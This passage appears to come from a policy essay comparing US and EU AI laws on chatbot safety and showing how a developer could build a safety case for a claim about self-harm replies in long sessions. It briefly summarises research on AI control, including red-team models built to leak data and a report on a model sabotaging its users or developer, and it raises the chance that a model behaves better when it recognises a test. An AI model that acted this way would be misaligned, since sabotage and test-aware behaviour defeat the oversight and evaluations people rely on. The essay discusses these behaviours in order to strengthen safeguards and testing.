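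One reader of the online summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the prohibition gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. Large developers still have to publish their assessments, but they can leave out how long their tests were so that they have one fewer statement to defend.

The law partly covers long runs inside a company. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to judge a public claim.

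New York's RAISE Act will be very similar to California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the text published by the New York State Senate, is nearly word for word the same. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It prohibits false or misleading statements and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The department could conceivably use its power to ask developers how long their tests are, at least for agents, but it would be acting under a law about catastrophic risk.

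The EU AI Act covers more. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they tested a model and what they found, and give this to the EU's AI Office on request. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also carry out adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. One death can count as a serious incident, so a suicide linked to a chatbot could require a report in Europe even if it fell far below California's threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

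A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply with the EU AI Act. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here means attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, so a chatbot that slowly reinforces one user's delusion is a poor fit for that category. The act separately bans some AI systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerable groups, but the ban doesn't require anyone to test long conversations.

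The code does require signatories to test models in conditions that match their expected use, including the tools the models will have. A ten-minute test of an agent that works for two days would be hard to defend under that standard. Signatories must also tell the AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. No other rule in the table comes as close to requiring a safety case.

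### Companion chatbots and limits on time

The laws on companion chatbots deal with self-harm directly. California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to publish details of the protocol. These requirements apply to users of all ages. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

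From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number is a weak measure of safety, since a case like Adam Raine's would add more than 100 referrals to it, by OpenAI's count. The report doesn't have to include how many dangerous replies occurred or how far into a conversation they came.

New York's law requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. It doesn't have to suggest a break, although the governor's announcement, carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists it under "Interrupt extended use". Assembly member Alex Bores argued that the reminder interrupts the process by which people develop feelings for a chatbot, according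 to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). His claim is about users, and the notice, like ChatGPT's break suggestions, doesn't change the model's context.

Whether New York's law covers a product depends partly on the product's memory. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) applies to systems that simulate a relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. A companion app that stored nothing between sessions would arguably not be covered. A general-purpose chatbot might not be either, because the law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California's broader definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs.

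Only one of these laws, California's SB 1119, addresses drift itself. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed with OpenAI's support. Under its full text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), the default settings for users under 18 will limit a continuous session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, and will turn memory off. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators may turn memory on by default for users aged 16 or 17 only if they have effective guardrails against "degradation" of their child safety measures, the same word OpenAI used in August 2025. The law suggests limits on multi-turn conversations as one such guardrail.

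Even in an hour, a teenager who sends a message every 30 seconds will send 120 messages and receive 120 replies. The law also lets operators store conversations for 16- and 17-year-olds to continue later, as long as they don't use them to build lasting profiles. At that rate for two hours a day, a user who kept returning to the same conversation could send 1,680 messages in a week, and all of the text might still be in the model's context. The law therefore limits the length of each sitting but not the total length of a conversation, which matters more for drift.

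The new law also removes SB 243's three-hour break reminder for minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and the new law sets no later date for this removal. The new limits, however, start on 1 July 2027. Unless the state closes the gap, California will apparently require no break reminders for the first six months of 2027.

SB 1119's publication rules are weaker than its testing rules. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risk of each harm the law covers, including severe psychological harm. It must summarize its test results, describe its methods and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. It doesn't have to publish this assessment, but it must publish a policy that describes how the chatbot is "designed to prevent covered harms". California will thus require operators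 to publish a claim about the chatbot's design, which is the type of claim that evidence constrains least.

### Who checks the evidence

Outside auditors could compare the two, and several schemes for using them are now starting. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to the US government in September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

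The companies will hire their auditors a month before the deadline for stating the minimum standards. It is not yet known which products and harms the audits will cover, who will qualify as an auditor, whether the public will see the results, or what happens to a company that fails. It is also unclear whether auditors will look at how long the tests run.

An audit of "internal controls" may not cover how a model behaves in long sessions. In accounting, the term means the procedures a company uses to make sure its own rules are followed. An auditor might confirm that a developer tests every model before release and that a named executive signs off on the results, and the company could pass even if every test conversation had only ten messages. A clean report would support a claim about process, such as "an outside firm has confirmed that we follow our testing policy", but not a claim about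 how the model behaves at message 300.

California's schemes are slower. Under SB 1119, companies that offer companion chatbots to children need an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and then every two years, although those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor must describe the tests the company used to check its safeguards, and the company must publish a summary of the results. Another new law sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

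A third law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of independent verification organizations that assess AI models. It takes effect on 1 January, and the state will convene working groups to help identify safety standards, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. These groups would be well suited to decide how long a test must be before a developer can describe a chatbot as safe for extended use. Without such a standard, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same ten-message tests were adequate.

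### How a safety case works

An auditor also needs to know how a developer gets from its tests to its claim. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and other dangerous industries set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has four parts:

- The claim states what is safe, for whom and under what conditions.
- The argument divides the claim into smaller claims and explains why the main one follows if they are all true.
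- The evidence, such as test results or records, supports each of the smaller claims.
- The doubts, which specialists call defeaters, are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it.

A developer might claim that its chatbot doesn't give self-harm instructions and cite 3,000 clean test sessions as evidence. A recorded conversation in which the chatbot gave such instructions would contradict the claim. If the grader turned out to be unable to recognize instructions phrased as fiction, the claim could still be true, but the 3,000 sessions would be much weaker evidence for it. In a good safety case, the developer lists both kinds of doubt and answers each one or admits that it can't.

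Researchers began to adapt safety cases to frontier models in earnest in 2024 and 2025. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that a developer uses internally and that might try to leak sensitive data. A red team builds models that try to leak data in a test environment. The argument then depends on three claims: that the red team got the most out of the model's abilities, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer is cautious when it extrapolates from the test. A claim about long sessions is most likely to fail on the second and third.

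*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much effort it takes to get around a model's safeguards, then uses a quantitative model to calculate how much that effort would deter people who want to cause harm. The developer can update the estimate after release, so the case continues to provide a measure of risk while the model is in use.

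Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied similar reasoning to a real model, arguing that the risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging its users or developer was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument for it. All three works concern severe risks, but the method applies equally well to a chatbot's replies to someone in crisis.

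### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that, in sessions of up to 200 turns with memory on, its assistant gives self-harm instructions at most once in 1,000 high-risk sessions.

It first has to define its terms. The 200 turns are 100 user messages and 100 replies. A session is high-risk if the user has expressed suicidal thoughts or an intent to self-harm, in that session or an earlier one. A session fails if any reply gives self-harm instructions, and clinicians decide what counts as instructions. Their definition should include feedback on a method the user proposes, since such feedback can do harm even if the model never suggests a method itself.

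The argument has five steps:

| Step | Evidence needed | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test sessions resemble real high-risk sessions | Scenarios based on a random sample of real high-risk sessions; a check that simulated users write like real ones | The software that finds high-risk sessions may miss people who hide their distress |
| 2. The tested system is the one people use | Tests in the consumer app, with its system prompt, filters and memories from many earlier sessions | A simulated history may lack the outdated and contradictory notes that build up over a year |
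| 3. At most 1 in 1,000 sessions like these fails | About 3,500 different scenarios, each run to 200 turns, with no failures found | The model may recognize that it is in a test and behave better |
| 4. The grader misses few failures | Known failures planted at different points in long transcripts; clinicians' review of every flagged session | Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones |
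| 5. The result stays true after release | New tests after every relevant change; regular review of real sessions | The product may change faster than the developer can retest it |

The figure of 3,500 depends on the fourth step. With a perfect grader, 3,000 clean sessions would be enough for 95% confidence. If the grader instead catches 180 of 200 planted failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, and the developer would need about 3,500 clean sessions to allow for failures the grader might have missed. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, and with messages as long as in the earlier example, those sessions would cost about $60,000, not including the simulated users, the grader and the earlier sessions that fill the memory.

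Every session must run for the full 200 turns, even if a real user might have left earlier. Some scenarios should also put the only sign of danger in an earlier session, so that the test covers cases where the memory system failed to store it.

The first step is the weakest. Suppose the software finds 80% of high-risk sessions, of which 0.05% fail, and misses the other 20%, of which 0.5% fail. The overall rate is then 0.14%, which is higher than the 0.1% the developer claims, but tests based on the sessions the software finds would suggest a rate of only 0.05%. Testing more of these sessions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Clinicians could help by reading a random sample of ordinary sessions for signs of distress that the software missed. Complaints, court cases and reports from crisis lines could also reveal people the software missed, though not how many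 there are.

It is also hard to rule out that the model recognizes when it is being tested. The developer can look for signs that the model is treating a session as a test, and check whether it behaves better in those sessions than in others. The developer can also replay real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, but replays can't replace full sessions.

### When to withdraw the claim

A developer should decide what would make it withdraw the claim before publishing it, because it will be tempted to explain away bad results later. Under one reasonable rule, clinicians would review a random sample of real high-risk sessions that had memory on and came close to 200 turns. The developer would withdraw the claim if the clinicians confirmed four or more failures in the latest 3,000 sessions reviewed. Four in 3,000 is a rate of 0.13%, just above the claimed maximum.

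If the true rate were 0.02%, a batch of 3,000 sessions would trigger the rule about 0.3% of the time. The chance would rise to about 7% at a true rate of 0.05%, and to about 98% at 0.3%, which is three times the claimed maximum. A developer whose true rate was exactly 0.1% would have to withdraw a true claim about a third of the time, so it is safer to make a weaker claim than the tests seem to allow.

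Since people in danger may rely on the claim, the developer should withdraw it when the evidence stops supporting it, without waiting for statistically significant evidence that it is false. Reaching significance would take seven failures, and a model that failed at three times the claimed rate would still produce fewer than seven in about one batch out of five.

The developer should suspend the claim after even one failure if clinicians trace it to a cause that could affect many sessions, such as memory notes that leave out suicidal remarks. The claim should stay suspended until the developer has fixed the cause and run new tests. The developer should also suspend the claim after any untested change to the model, system prompt, filters or memory.

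This monitoring would intrude on users' privacy, since strangers would read thousands of conversations in which people discuss suicide. It is also impractical for companies with few users. A small developer might need years to collect 3,000 long, high-risk sessions, and would have replaced the model by then. It should instead make a weaker claim, such as that fewer than 1 in 100 such sessions fail.

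### Weak evidence in a strong format

Critics object that a safety case can make weak evidence look rigorous. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format encourages this, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

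An AI developer has the same incentive. It could fill in all five steps of the example with plausible documents and never seriously ask whether its simulated users resemble people in crisis. The number at the top, one in 1,000, would look precise even though the first step rested on a guess.

Defenders of safety cases usually reply that a developer without one relies on the same guess but doesn't write it down. The claim "Our assistant is designed to keep users safe" also assumes that the test users were realistic, but a reader can't see or challenge that assumption. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and clearer and call them "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for dangers.

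This reply is convincing only if somebody with no stake in the product tries to refute the argument, because a safety case that only its authors have read adds little credibility to the claim it supports. The developer could pay an outside team for each serious doubt it finds, and publish any unresolved doubts alongside the claim. An auditor hired under the Accord could take on this role if the standards due in January require it.
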